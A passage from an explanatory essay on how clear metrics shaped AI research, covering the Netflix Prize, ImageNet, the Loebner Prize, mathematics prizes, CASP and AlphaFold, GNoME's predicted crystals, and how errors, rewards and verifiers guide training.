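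It is unclear how much the races contributed to today's driverless cars. In *Grand Challenge*, a page in its official history, DARPA credits them with creating a research community that made fleets of such vehicles a near certainty. In a 2014 account, DARPA acknowledged that the effects are not easy to quantify. The races certainly brought in new people, since 160 of the 195 teams that applied in 2005 had not applied the year before.

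### A tenth off the error in film ratings

Netflix rented DVDs by post in 2006, and its customers rated films from one to five stars. Its program Cinematch used these ratings to predict how each customer would rate other films. On 2 October 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone who could make the predictions 10% more accurate.

The measure of accuracy was the *root mean squared error*. If *r* is a customer's actual rating, *r̂* is the predicted one, and there are *N* ratings to predict, then

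$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (\hat{r} - r)^2}$$

Suppose a program predicts three ratings and misses by 0, 1 and 2 stars. The squares of the misses are 0, 1 and 4, their average is about 1.67, and the square root of that is about 1.29. Because of the squaring, one large miss raises the result more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes how entrants had to predict two further sets of ratings that Netflix withheld. A public leaderboard showed their scores on one set, but Netflix chose the winner by their scores on the other, which it kept secret. An entrant therefore could not win by submitting repeatedly and keeping whatever happened to raise the public score.

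Cinematch had an error of 0.9525 on the secret set, so the target was 0.8572. More than 50,000 people took part, according to Feuerverger (2012). In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival team had the same score to four decimal places but lost under Netflix's rule for ties because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

The whole improvement was about a tenth of a star on a five-star scale. Netflix knew it was measuring something narrower than good recommendations. In *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper he wrote while working at the company, Amatriain calls rating error a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate and quantify.

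Koren, who was on the winning team, found an example of what this proxy missed. His simplest formula starts with the average of all ratings and adjusts it for the film and the customer. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than other films, and Joe usually gives 0.3 less than other people, the formula predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars. It doesn't model Joe's taste and would put the films in the same order for every customer, so it couldn't produce personal recommendations. Yet Koren refined the formula, still without modeling personal taste, until it beat Cinematch, a commercial recommendation system, on the contest's own measure. One refinement was to allow for how many films a customer had rated that day. The formula's error on the public set fell to 0.9278, compared with 0.9514 for Cinematch.

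An average error can also fall while the errors on the hardest cases do not. People tend to love or hate the comedy *Napoleon Dynamite*, and predicting which was a well-known problem during the contest. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, checked the winning predictions and found an error of 1.1934 for this film, the largest for any film with more than 50,000 ratings. An entrant had done at least as well on it long before the contest ended.

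### What Netflix kept

Many accounts of the prize end with Netflix discarding the winning program. Orr and Kang write that the company never implemented it because it was too complex. They also write, citing a trade-press article, that it combined 104 algorithms. Amatriain's figures are probably more reliable, since he worked at Netflix. He reports 107 algorithms in the entry that won the first progress prize in 2007, and "hundreds" of models in the final winner.

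Netflix did use the two best algorithms from the 2007 entry. One was *matrix factorisation*, which describes each customer and each film with a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. Netflix's engineers had to adapt both to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to include new ratings as customers added them. Both were still running in 2013, and Gomez-Uribe (2015) confirms that Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

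Netflix stopped there partly because the remaining algorithms added little accuracy. Together the two algorithms had an error of 0.88, about 7.5% lower than Cinematch's. The full set of 107 had an error 8.43% lower, so the other 105 had added less than one percentage point. Getting from there to 10% took two more years and many more models. Entrants had good reason to do this work, because the score didn't depend on how complicated a program was or how much it would cost to run. When Netflix tested some of the newer methods, it decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort.

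Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and it could soon see what people watched, where they paused and whether they finished. Predicting what customers would choose to watch became more useful than predicting how many stars they would give it. The Netflix Prize went on rewarding predictions of star ratings until 2009, because an organiser can't fairly change the goal while thousands of people are competing.

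Netflix got two useful algorithms and a great deal of published research from its prize contest. The contest produced effective methods for reducing rating error. The early methods were worth having, but the later ones mainly helped teams win the prize.

### ImageNet's third year

ImageNet began as a dataset. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, wanted it to cover every kind of object that people commonly see. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she took about 22,000 nouns from a database of English words and collected 14 million pictures of the things they named. Her group calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to select and label the pictures. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website did it in two years, with three people checking each image.

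The dataset attracted little interest when it came out in 2009, so Li turned part of it into an annual competition, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each image and was marked correct if any of them matched the label. This "top-5" rule allowed for photographs that show more than one object. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, a program that answers "sofa" is not wrong, even if the label is "dog". But the rule also gave full marks to a program whose first four guesses were absurd if the fifth matched the label. It did not require the program to locate the dog in the picture or describe what the dog was doing.

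Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010, and fewer entered in 2011. The winners used support vector machines, an established technique, and barely improved on earlier work. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet dataset, began to wonder whether she had been wrong to expect that a larger dataset would lead to better image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, which scored 85%, ten percentage points better than the 2011 winner.

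Few researchers had expected this. Li had thought neural networks were outdated. Because she had set the task and chosen the metric without them in mind, nobody could say that the test had been built to favour them. Yann LeCun told the audience at the results session that it was "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Within months Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed, and Nvidia's graphics processors became the standard hardware for training neural networks.

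The contest persuaded people quickly, but it did not produce the method by itself, since the same rules and data had brought only small gains for two years. Hinton's group had already used graphics processors for speech recognition in 2009. If Li had given up after 2011, someone would probably have used another dataset to show how well large neural networks worked, though convincing everyone else might have taken longer.

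### The Loebner Prize

In 1990 the businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could pass for a person in conversation. The contest was a version of the test that Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. Judges exchanged typed messages with hidden programs and people, then decided which were which. Each year a smaller award went to the program that seemed most human. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019, and nobody won the full prize.

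Mainstream researchers mostly ignored or disliked the Loebner Prize. Marvin Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop. The entries tended to rely on evasion. When a questioner asked one program where its nose was, it replied by asking why he was so interested.

The lack of a precise metric probably doesn't fully explain why the contest attracted few research groups. The verdict depended on who the judges were, what they asked and how long they had, but the organisers could have reported the share of judges who mistook each program for a person, which would have been a rough metric. The TREC document-search tests also relied on human assessors, and they attracted many research groups.

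Those groups could reuse the assessors' decisions to test their programs at home, and a small improvement showed up in their scores. Entrants to the Loebner Prize had to wait for the judges and then learned very little from them. Conversation draws on grammar, general knowledge, memory and humour, and they couldn't tell from the verdict which of these had failed. In the 1990s every program was so far from passing that a real advance in one of these skills would hardly have changed the result. Adding another evasive joke took less work and might work better. The 2004 desert race also failed by its own rule, but every team that got off the start line knew how far its vehicle had gone and where it had stopped.

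Robot football suggests that a distant goal need not deter researchers. The organisers of RoboCup, which started in the 1990s, want robots to beat the human world champions within fifty years. The first small robots played on a table-tennis table, and the organisers have made the rules harder each year, keeping the next step within reach. Thousands of people have taken part. But football also has a clear score, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of the gradual steps.

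The Loebner Prize's poor design seems to have done at least as much damage as its reliance on judges, though the two problems are connected. A quick automatic score would have let entrants measure small improvements, but nobody knew how to write one for conversation.

### Prizes for mathematics

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets announced in 2023, shows the same pressure towards automatic scoring. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people mark written proofs. XTX offered $5 million for the first publicly shared AI model to reach gold-medal standard. But its first progress prizes, which were smaller, used problems with whole-number answers that a program can check instantly. A model could therefore get full marks for a faulty argument that ended in the right number. The winner solved 29 of 50 unseen problems in 2024,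 and the next round's winner solved 34 of 50 in 2025.

The requirement to share the model also had a large effect. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard on the actual Olympiad problems, with proofs graded by people. Neither company had made its model public, so neither qualified for the $5 million prize.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prizes, worth $1 million for each of seven problems, rely much more on human judgement. A solution must appear in a recognised publication, stand for at least two years afterwards, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, but under these rules nobody can collect the money before late 2028. The delay gives experts time to look for mistakes, although proof checkers have already verified this proof. Alpöge also announced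 the proof without a paper, and the rules require publication.

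## Why did DeepMind choose protein structure prediction?

Protein structure prediction had a competition with clear results long before AI companies took an interest in the problem. Since 1994, researchers had tried to predict the shapes of proteins before laboratories published the answers, and for many years even the best predictions were poor. DeepMind took up the problem in 2016, just after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Its program AlphaFold won the competition in 2018 and 2020.

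A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. In X-ray crystallography, researchers crystallize the protein, fire X-rays at the crystals and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, cites an estimate that each structure takes about 12 months and costs about $120,000. At the time, scientists knew of more than 200 million proteins but had measured the structures of fewer than 200,000.

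Researchers had good reason to think a program could predict the rest. The chemist Christian Anfinsen made a protein unfold and found that it always folded back into the same shape. In 1961 he concluded that the order of the amino acids entirely determines a protein's structure, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024).

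### Hassabis's conditions

In his 2024 Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed three features of a problem that suits AI. He gave them again in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026):

- The problem has a massive combinatorial search space, which means that the parts of an answer can combine in far too many ways for a computer to try them all.
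- It has a clear *objective function*, a quantity that a program can try to make as large or as small as possible.
- There is enough data to learn from, or an accurate simulator that can generate more, or ideally both.

Proteins easily meet the first condition. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says a chain of 100 amino acids has at least 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes, and Hassabis puts the number at about 10<sup>300</sup> for a typical protein. A computer testing a trillion shapes a second would need 10<sup>35</sup> seconds to try even the smaller number, and the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

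The objective is less obvious for proteins than for Go, where it is to win. For natural systems, Hassabis suggests minimising free energy, a physical quantity that should be lowest when a protein has settled into its shape. But AlphaFold learned mainly from measured structures, and the competition scored it by how closely its predictions matched such structures. This kind of scoring works only for proteins whose structures a laboratory has measured.

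Hassabis adds that solving the problem should have a huge impact. He looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research, and counts protein structure as one because knowing it helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs.

He gave this list after sharing the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and people explaining a success may remember their plan as tidier than it was. The list would be easier to test if DeepMind also described the problems it had considered and rejected.

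### From Foldit to Seoul

Hassabis came across protein structure prediction as an undergraduate, long before DeepMind existed. He told Scientific American that it had been on his list of problems for AI since the 1990s, when biologist friends kept bringing it up.

In 2009, while doing research at MIT, Hassabis heard about *Foldit*, an online game from the University of Washington in which players with no training in biology fold proteins on screen and earn points for plausible shapes. Tens of thousands of people played, and in several documented cases they found better structures than the algorithms of the time. In the BBC interview *DeepMind co-founder*, just after the 2020 result, Hassabis said that players seemed to have trained their intuition to do what brute-force computing could not, which made him think AI might imitate that intuition. He was interested in the players' skill, although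 *Foldit* needed a score to work as a game.

On 13 March 2016, two days before the last game against Lee, a documentary crew filmed Hassabis walking through Seoul with his AlphaGo colleague David Silver. Hassabis returned to the idea of protein folding, saying he was sure that DeepMind could now solve it and that doing so would be "just huge". He doesn't mention a metric in the part of the conversation that Kahn quotes.

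In an undated interview with the Academy of Achievement, an American organisation that honours prominent people, Hassabis gives three reasons for working on structure prediction: biologists want the structures, experiments take years, and the results might eventually help research on Alzheimer's disease. The interview seems to date from before DeepMind's success, because he describes structure prediction as something "we'd like to do".

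But he was already thinking in terms of search and objectives. In another undated interview excerpt from the Academy of Achievement, he calls AlphaGo and AlphaZero "optimization programs" that are given a goal and find a path through a "massive combinatorial space". He describes AlphaZero as new, so the interview probably dates from about 2018. The root-node condition also predates the Nobel lecture, since Pushmeet Kohli, who ran DeepMind's science division, used the term in Kahn's article on the day the 2020 results came out.

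Kahn writes that DeepMind set out in 2016, shortly after the match in Seoul, to win the protein competition. That goal is the best evidence that the metric mattered. John Moult, who co-founded the competition, thinks a clear result was part of the attraction. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, he says DeepMind chose a problem where it could show the world and itself "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. He was speaking ten years later about his own competition, so he isn't neutral, but his account fits the company's earlier use of games.

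Protein structure prediction probably became a candidate because it had a clear score, but many other problems also had clear scores in 2016. Hassabis preferred it to the alternatives because he had long been interested in it and because the answer would be valuable to biologists.

### How CASP works

The competition is called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. Moult told Chemistry World that when he began calculating protein structures, he was shocked by how hard it was to know whether a method worked. He and Krzysztof Fidelis started CASP in 1994, and there has been a round every two years since. The current rules are on the website for the 17th round, CASP (2026):

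1. The organisers ask laboratories for structures that they are about to solve or publish.
2. CASP releases the sequence of each molecule but not its structure.
3. Entrants submit their predicted structures before a deadline.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.
5. The organisers publish the predictions and scores, and entrants meet to discuss them.

CASP is a *blind evaluation*, in which entrants don't know the answers when they submit. It is a stricter test than MNIST or ImageNet because each round has new proteins, while researchers reused the same images in those datasets. Assessors may not enter the part of the competition they judge. Entrants must describe their methods to be recognized by the assessors or have a chance to speak at the conference, much as DARPA required its speech teams to explain their systems.

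People still make some decisions after seeing the predictions. The assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add metrics they consider appropriate. They also apply the old criteria where they can, so that a change of metric isn't mistaken for progress.

The best-known metric is the *global distance test total score*, or GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks the position of each *residue*, the chemists' word for an amino acid in a chain. It uses one atom per residue, the alpha-carbon, as University of Virginia Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* explains. It then works out the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their measured positions and takes the average. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. If *P*<sub>1</sub> is the percentage within 1 angstrom, and so on, then

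$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Suppose that 60% of the residues are within 1 angstrom, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8. The score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100)/4, or 83.75.

The wider limits give credit for partial success. A rough prediction with percentages of 0, 10, 50 and 90 scores 37.5, so researchers can tell that part of the shape is right and can measure small improvements. Entrants to the Loebner Prize had no comparable measure. GDT_TS also limits the effect of large errors, whereas the Netflix Prize's metric squared every error. A residue 9 angstroms out of place lowers the score as much as one 90 angstroms out, so one badly placed loop can't ruin the score of an otherwise good structure.

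Moult considers a prediction that scores 90 or more at CASP equivalent to an experimental result. A target of 100 would be unreasonable, because the measurements contain errors too. At a score of 90, biologists could begin to use a prediction in place of a measurement, whereas the 10% target in the Netflix Prize was a round number.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

Before 2018, the best entrants reached an accuracy of about 40%, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. AlphaFold reached almost 60% in 2018. It had the highest score on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, while the next team had the highest score on three.

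The first AlphaFold built on earlier research that found clues to protein structure in evolution. As a protein evolves, two amino acids that touch in its folded form tend to change together. If one has an electric charge, for example, the other usually has the opposite charge. A program can compare related proteins from many species and look for positions that change together. Earlier programs mostly predicted whether two amino acids were in contact. DeepMind's network predicted the distance between them, which gave it more information to learn from because a predicted distance can be slightly or badly wrong. A second network predicted angles, and a conventional program refined the resulting structure.

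AlphaFold had won, but it matched the accuracy of crystallography on only about three of the 104 proteins. DeepMind tried to improve the program but decided about six months later that it would never be accurate enough. The team started again under John Jumper, a specialist in protein physics, and for months the new version was no better than the old one. The new version used a single neural network to predict a complete structure from the protein's sequence and related sequences, and gave a confidence score for every amino acid.

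In November 2019 Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who prepared DeepMind's internal tests, tried the new version on about 50 proteins that had only recently become public. Many predictions were within 1.5 angstroms. She suspected that some of the test proteins had slipped into the training data, but the team searched for several days and found no such mistake.

At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92 across all the proteins and 87 on the hardest. On proteins of medium difficulty, the best predictions from other entrants averaged 75, ten points higher than two years earlier. Moult suspected that the answers had leaked, so he had the biologist Andrei Lupas try the program on a protein whose structure nobody had worked out. Lupas had struggled with the X-ray data for almost a decade. Using AlphaFold's prediction, he found the structure in half an hour.

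CASP compared AlphaFold with other research groups and their software, not with people working unaided. "Superhuman" here means that AlphaFold outperformed specialists using the best tools they had.

### Was it the data or the metric?

The metric alone doesn't explain why the problem became solvable. CASP had run blind tests since 1994, but Hassabis's chart of the winning scores shows little progress in the decade before AlphaFold.

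Data had been accumulating for longer in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the structures they measure. Hassabis gives the number available to AlphaFold as about 150,000 in his conversation with Manyika and about 170,000 in his Nobel lecture. Measuring 170,000 structures at $120,000 each would cost about $20 billion, but DeepMind got them for free. Hassabis thinks they were "just about enough", and DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that an earlier version had predicted.

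The data alone weren't enough either. Every entrant could download the same structures, and AlphaFold's accuracy rose from about 60% to about 90% in two years, during which the archive can't have changed much. Most of that gain must have come from the new design.

RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, folds into complicated shapes as proteins do. Researchers have organised blind tests for RNA too, and CASP added it in 2022. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 2024. On 42 RNA targets, neural networks did no better than traditional methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless the entrants had a related structure to copy from. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, though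 they accept that RNA may be inherently harder to predict.

Programs also often mispredict how antibodies, which are proteins, attach to foreign molecules, even though CASP scores these predictions as carefully as the others. An antibody and its target have not evolved together as the parts of a single protein have, so programs can't find matching evolutionary changes in the two.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that write their own code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

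That last result shows how proteins differ from Go. DeepMind's first idea was to use AlphaGo's method of improving by playing against itself. But folding is not a two-player game, and as Hassabis told Kahn, "You're sort of playing against Nature." A Go program can score every game it plays, but a protein program can generate any number of shapes without a reliable way to score them until a laboratory has measured the protein.

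The data and the metric came from the same experiments, since each measured structure could serve as a training example or as the answer to a test. A round of CASP needs only about a hundred structures, while 150,000 were barely enough to train AlphaFold. The RNA results suggest that a good test achieves little where training data are scarce. But without CASP, DeepMind would have found it much harder to recognise in 2018 that its winning program wasn't good enough.

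### What GDT_TS doesn't measure

AlphaFold predicts only a protein's final structure, although people often say it solved "protein folding". Anfinsen's result left biologists with the puzzle of how a chain reaches that structure within milliseconds when so many others are possible. A program can score 100 on GDT_TS without showing anything about how the chain folds.

Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, and Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a "static snapshot". A prediction that exactly matches one measured shape can get a perfect score even if the protein spends much of its time in another.

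Some proteins don't have a fixed shape. Scientists think that about 30% of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus are *disordered*, which Hassabis compares to floppy strings. Many of them play a part in diseases, including those in which brain cells die. The metric requires a measured position for each residue, so it can't be used to score a region that has no settled position. Researchers can, however, treat a low confidence score from AlphaFold as a reason to check whether a region is disordered.

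GDT_TS measures the position of only one main-chain atom per residue, so it leaves out most of a protein's atoms, including all the side chains. Drug designers need those details because a drug usually attaches to a small pocket in the protein. They also need to know how tightly the drug attaches, whether it reaches the right part of the body, and whether it harms the patient.

DeepMind knew that a system could win CASP without being useful. Jumper said the team wanted "a system that matters to biologists", and it included confidence scores, which had a practical use but weren't needed in a competition for accuracy. More than two million researchers had used AlphaFold 2 by October 2024. For single proteins, the CASP score turned out to be a good proxy for something biologists wanted, even though it left out much of what proteins do.

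### CASP after AlphaFold

By 2024 CASP's original test had become too easy. The metric was still exact, but scores for single proteins hardly rose because predictions were already about as close to the measurements as experimental error allowed. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants predicted the correct overall fold for every target. Most of the remaining weak predictions were for large proteins.

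For much of CASP's history, methods with human input did better than fully automatic ones, but in 2024 an automatic server had the best average score for single proteins. Most of the successful entrants used some version of AlphaFold and improved its results by running it many times or giving it better evolutionary data.

CASP had already begun to score harder problems, including how several proteins fit together and how small molecules, such as drugs, attach to proteins. For the first problem, the assessors check which residues touch where the proteins meet, and the best predictions in 2024 had a median score of about 0.8 out of 1. For the second, the pharmaceutical companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 examples. Neural networks beat the older methods on these but often fell short of experimental accuracy, even though the examples were fairly easy.

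For the 2026 round, the organisers chose areas where AI had yet to succeed, including antibodies attached to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins that take several shapes, and very large structures. Some are hard to score as well as to predict. When a protein takes several shapes, there may be no single measured structure, so assessors calculate what a laboratory instrument would detect if the prediction were right and compare that with the real readings.

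The results came out in Rome at the end of November 2026. The news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and antibody-type complexes (毛 and 杨, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best structure. The rankings compare the team with its rivals and don't measure how often its predictions were accurate enough to use.

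Some of the most advanced work now takes place outside CASP. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Boltz-2, an open program from MIT, also predicts how strongly a drug will attach to a protein. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. The company reports that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of drug-like molecules and predicts attachment strength better than the best physics-based methods.

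In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is building open versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, called Isomorphic's model "a major advance." He was especially impressed that it worked on molecules very unlike those in its training data. But Isomorphic has kept its methods secret, so other researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from private data. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential. A rule like CASP's, which requires entrants to describe their methods, would help settle the question.

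By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members left, and others joined Isomorphic or different projects. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose earlier work helped make AlphaFold possible, said she would have done the same. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. The clear target that gave DeepMind a reason to start also gave it a reason to stop, although Moult lists several related problems that nobody has fully solved.

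### Weather, fusion and mathematics

Hassabis told Manyika that all the problems DeepMind tries to work on share the features on his list. In his Nobel lecture, he names several that DeepMind had tackled by then. The table compares five of them by what counts as success and what the programs learned from.

| Problem | What counts as a better result | Data or simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | A smaller distance from the measured structure | About 150,000 to 170,000 measured structures |
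| Weather forecasting | A smaller error when the forecast day arrives | Decades of weather records |
| Controlling a fusion reactor | Hot gas that stays closer to the shape engineers want | A simulator of the reactor |
| Multiplying matrices | Fewer multiplications, with an exactly correct answer | The program's own attempts, which it can check |
| Finding new materials | A crystal with lower calculated energy than its competitors | Known crystals and a physics calculation |

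All five have a clear objective and a supply of data or trials, but they fit the condition about search less well. Finding a way to multiply matrices is a search through possible methods, and DeepMind treated it as a single-player game. A weather program, however, mostly learns how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next and doesn't search through possible forecasts. A program that detects eye disease in retinal scans, also on the lecture's list, doesn't search either. The objective and the data seem to have been stricter requirements than search.

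The problems also differ in how closely the score matches the purpose. Users of matrix multiplication want a faster correct method, though it must also run well on real computers. A fusion controller, however, can keep the gas in place perfectly without making fusion power affordable.

Hassabis considers it much harder for AI to think of a conjecture that mathematicians would find beautiful or meaningful than to prove one. A proof checker can verify a proof, but there is no comparable test for whether a conjecture is worth posing.

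### Two million predicted crystals

DeepMind's work on materials led to a public dispute over whether its measure of success matched the purpose of the research. In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. It offered 381,000 of the most promising to other researchers for experiments, according to Academy of Achievement's *Sir Demis Hassabis*. Better materials could improve batteries, solar cells and computer chips.

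DeepMind built GNoME to find stable crystals, meaning ones whose atoms would not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. A standard physics calculation estimates that energy, so a computer can score a crystal that nobody has made. This avoids a problem DeepMind had with proteins, where it could not score a new prediction until a laboratory had measured the structure. But the score is itself a prediction, and researchers still have to work out how to make the crystal and what to use it for.

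Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 381,000 structures and published a critique in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that would make them impractical. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they thought should be reserved for compounds with a demonstrated use.

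Google DeepMind stood by its paper, replying that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. The paper had counted 736, which is good evidence that the calculation often picks out compounds that can exist. Those 736 are only about 0.2% of the 381,000 predictions, but this doesn't suggest the rest are wrong, because hardly anyone has tried to make them.

The reply answers the doubt about credibility better than the doubt about usefulness. A crystal can exist and still be no better than the materials already in use. To find out, researchers would have to make it and measure the property they need, such as how well it conducts electricity. That property differs from one use to the next. Few people wanted a stable crystal for its own sake, whereas AlphaFold's users had wanted protein structures for decades before a program could predict them.

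## Does a clear score make a problem easier for AI to solve?

DeepMind could sift through millions of possible crystals because a computer could score each one without a laboratory. Some prominent AI researchers think progress throughout the field depends on this kind of automatic scoring, because a system can't become very good at a task unless something checks its attempts. In their view, researchers concentrated on scored problems out of necessity, not merely out of habit or to satisfy sponsors.

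DARPA and CASP used scores to compare finished systems. A score can also be part of a system, as an error to reduce during training, a reward for good attempts, or a way to pick the best of many attempts.

### Errors and rewards

Most neural networks learn by reducing an *error*. A training program compares the network's output with a known right answer and works out how the error would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers were slightly different. It then changes all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers and *L* for the error, each step is

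$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where ∇*L* is the list of slopes, one for each number, and η sets the size of the step.

Language models learn most of what they know in this way, by predicting the next word of a text. If a model gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its error on that word is −ln *p*. This is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The text itself contains the right answers, so developers can train a model on trillions of words without paying anyone to label them.

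This method needs an error that changes smoothly, but some clear metrics change only in jumps. If a program moves an amino acid from 3.9 to 2.1 angstroms away from its measured position, GDT_TS stays the same, because both distances lie between the metric's cutoffs of 2 and 4 angstroms. Developers often train on a smoother quantity and use the metric only for the final test.

A system can learn from a *reward* without seeing a right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. AlphaZero learned Go with wins and losses as its only reward. In a common version for language models, the model attempts the same question several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

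Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and two of a model's eight attempts at a problem are right. The average reward is 0.25. Training makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so an exact reward doesn't help with a problem the model never solves.

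### Five hundred attempts and a verifier

A filter needs no learning at all. The system makes many attempts, and a verifier throws out the bad ones. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a program has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the probability that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is about 99.3%. With a perfect verifier to pick out a correct attempt, the program can therefore deliver a right answer almost every time.

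A slightly faulty verifier changes the result dramatically. Suppose that it accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Of the 500 attempts, about 5 are right and 495 are wrong, so the verifier accepts the 5 right answers along with about 25 wrong ones. If *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

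To raise that share to 95%, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Harder problems need even better verifiers. If the chance that an answer is right falls to 0.1% and the verifier still accepts 5% of wrong answers, only about 2% of the accepted answers are right. So when right answers are rare, a proof checker is much more useful than a fairly good judge.

The 99.3% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that the program always solves one problem in a hundred and always fails on the others. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 500 attempts at a problem are no more likely to solve it than one attempt.

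Without a verifier, a user needs the first answer to be right, and may need the model to be right every time. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of getting at least one of four independent attempts right, but only a 66% chance of getting all four right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this unreliability with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed repeatedly on groups of four related questions.

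All these questions have clear answers, so a clear score evidently doesn't make a task easy for a model. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols.

### Sutton on systems that check themselves

The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can build up and maintain only the knowledge that it can verify for itself. He reasoned that if the system can't find its own mistakes, people must, and the system can't grow beyond what they can keep track of. He summed this up as "Never program anything bigger than your head".

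Sutton used chess as an example. Programmers had once written rules for choosing moves in different kinds of position. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs lost to ones that searched ahead. Deep Blue could check a move by searching through its consequences, but it couldn't check the formula it used to score positions, which people had tuned. Sutton thought the great strength of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, was that it could assess and improve its own formula.

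Sutton mainly criticized large collections of hand-entered facts. Such a system could contain the statement that birds have wings but had no way to check it. In a companion note (Sutton, 2001), he pointed out that a fact can be far easier to state than to verify. Even a partial check that there is a book on the table involves what one sees and feels when picking it up.

Sutton's principle gives little support to leaderboards. A robot could verify its own knowledge by reaching for the book, even without a benchmark for finding books. A speech recogniser in one of DARPA's tests could not detect which words it had got wrong, however exactly NIST scored it. Sutton wanted systems that keep learning from experience, and he later criticised language models because they don't. Patel's summary of his view in *Richard Sutton* is that these models can't learn on the job, so making them larger won't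 be enough.

### Wei and Karpathy on outside checks

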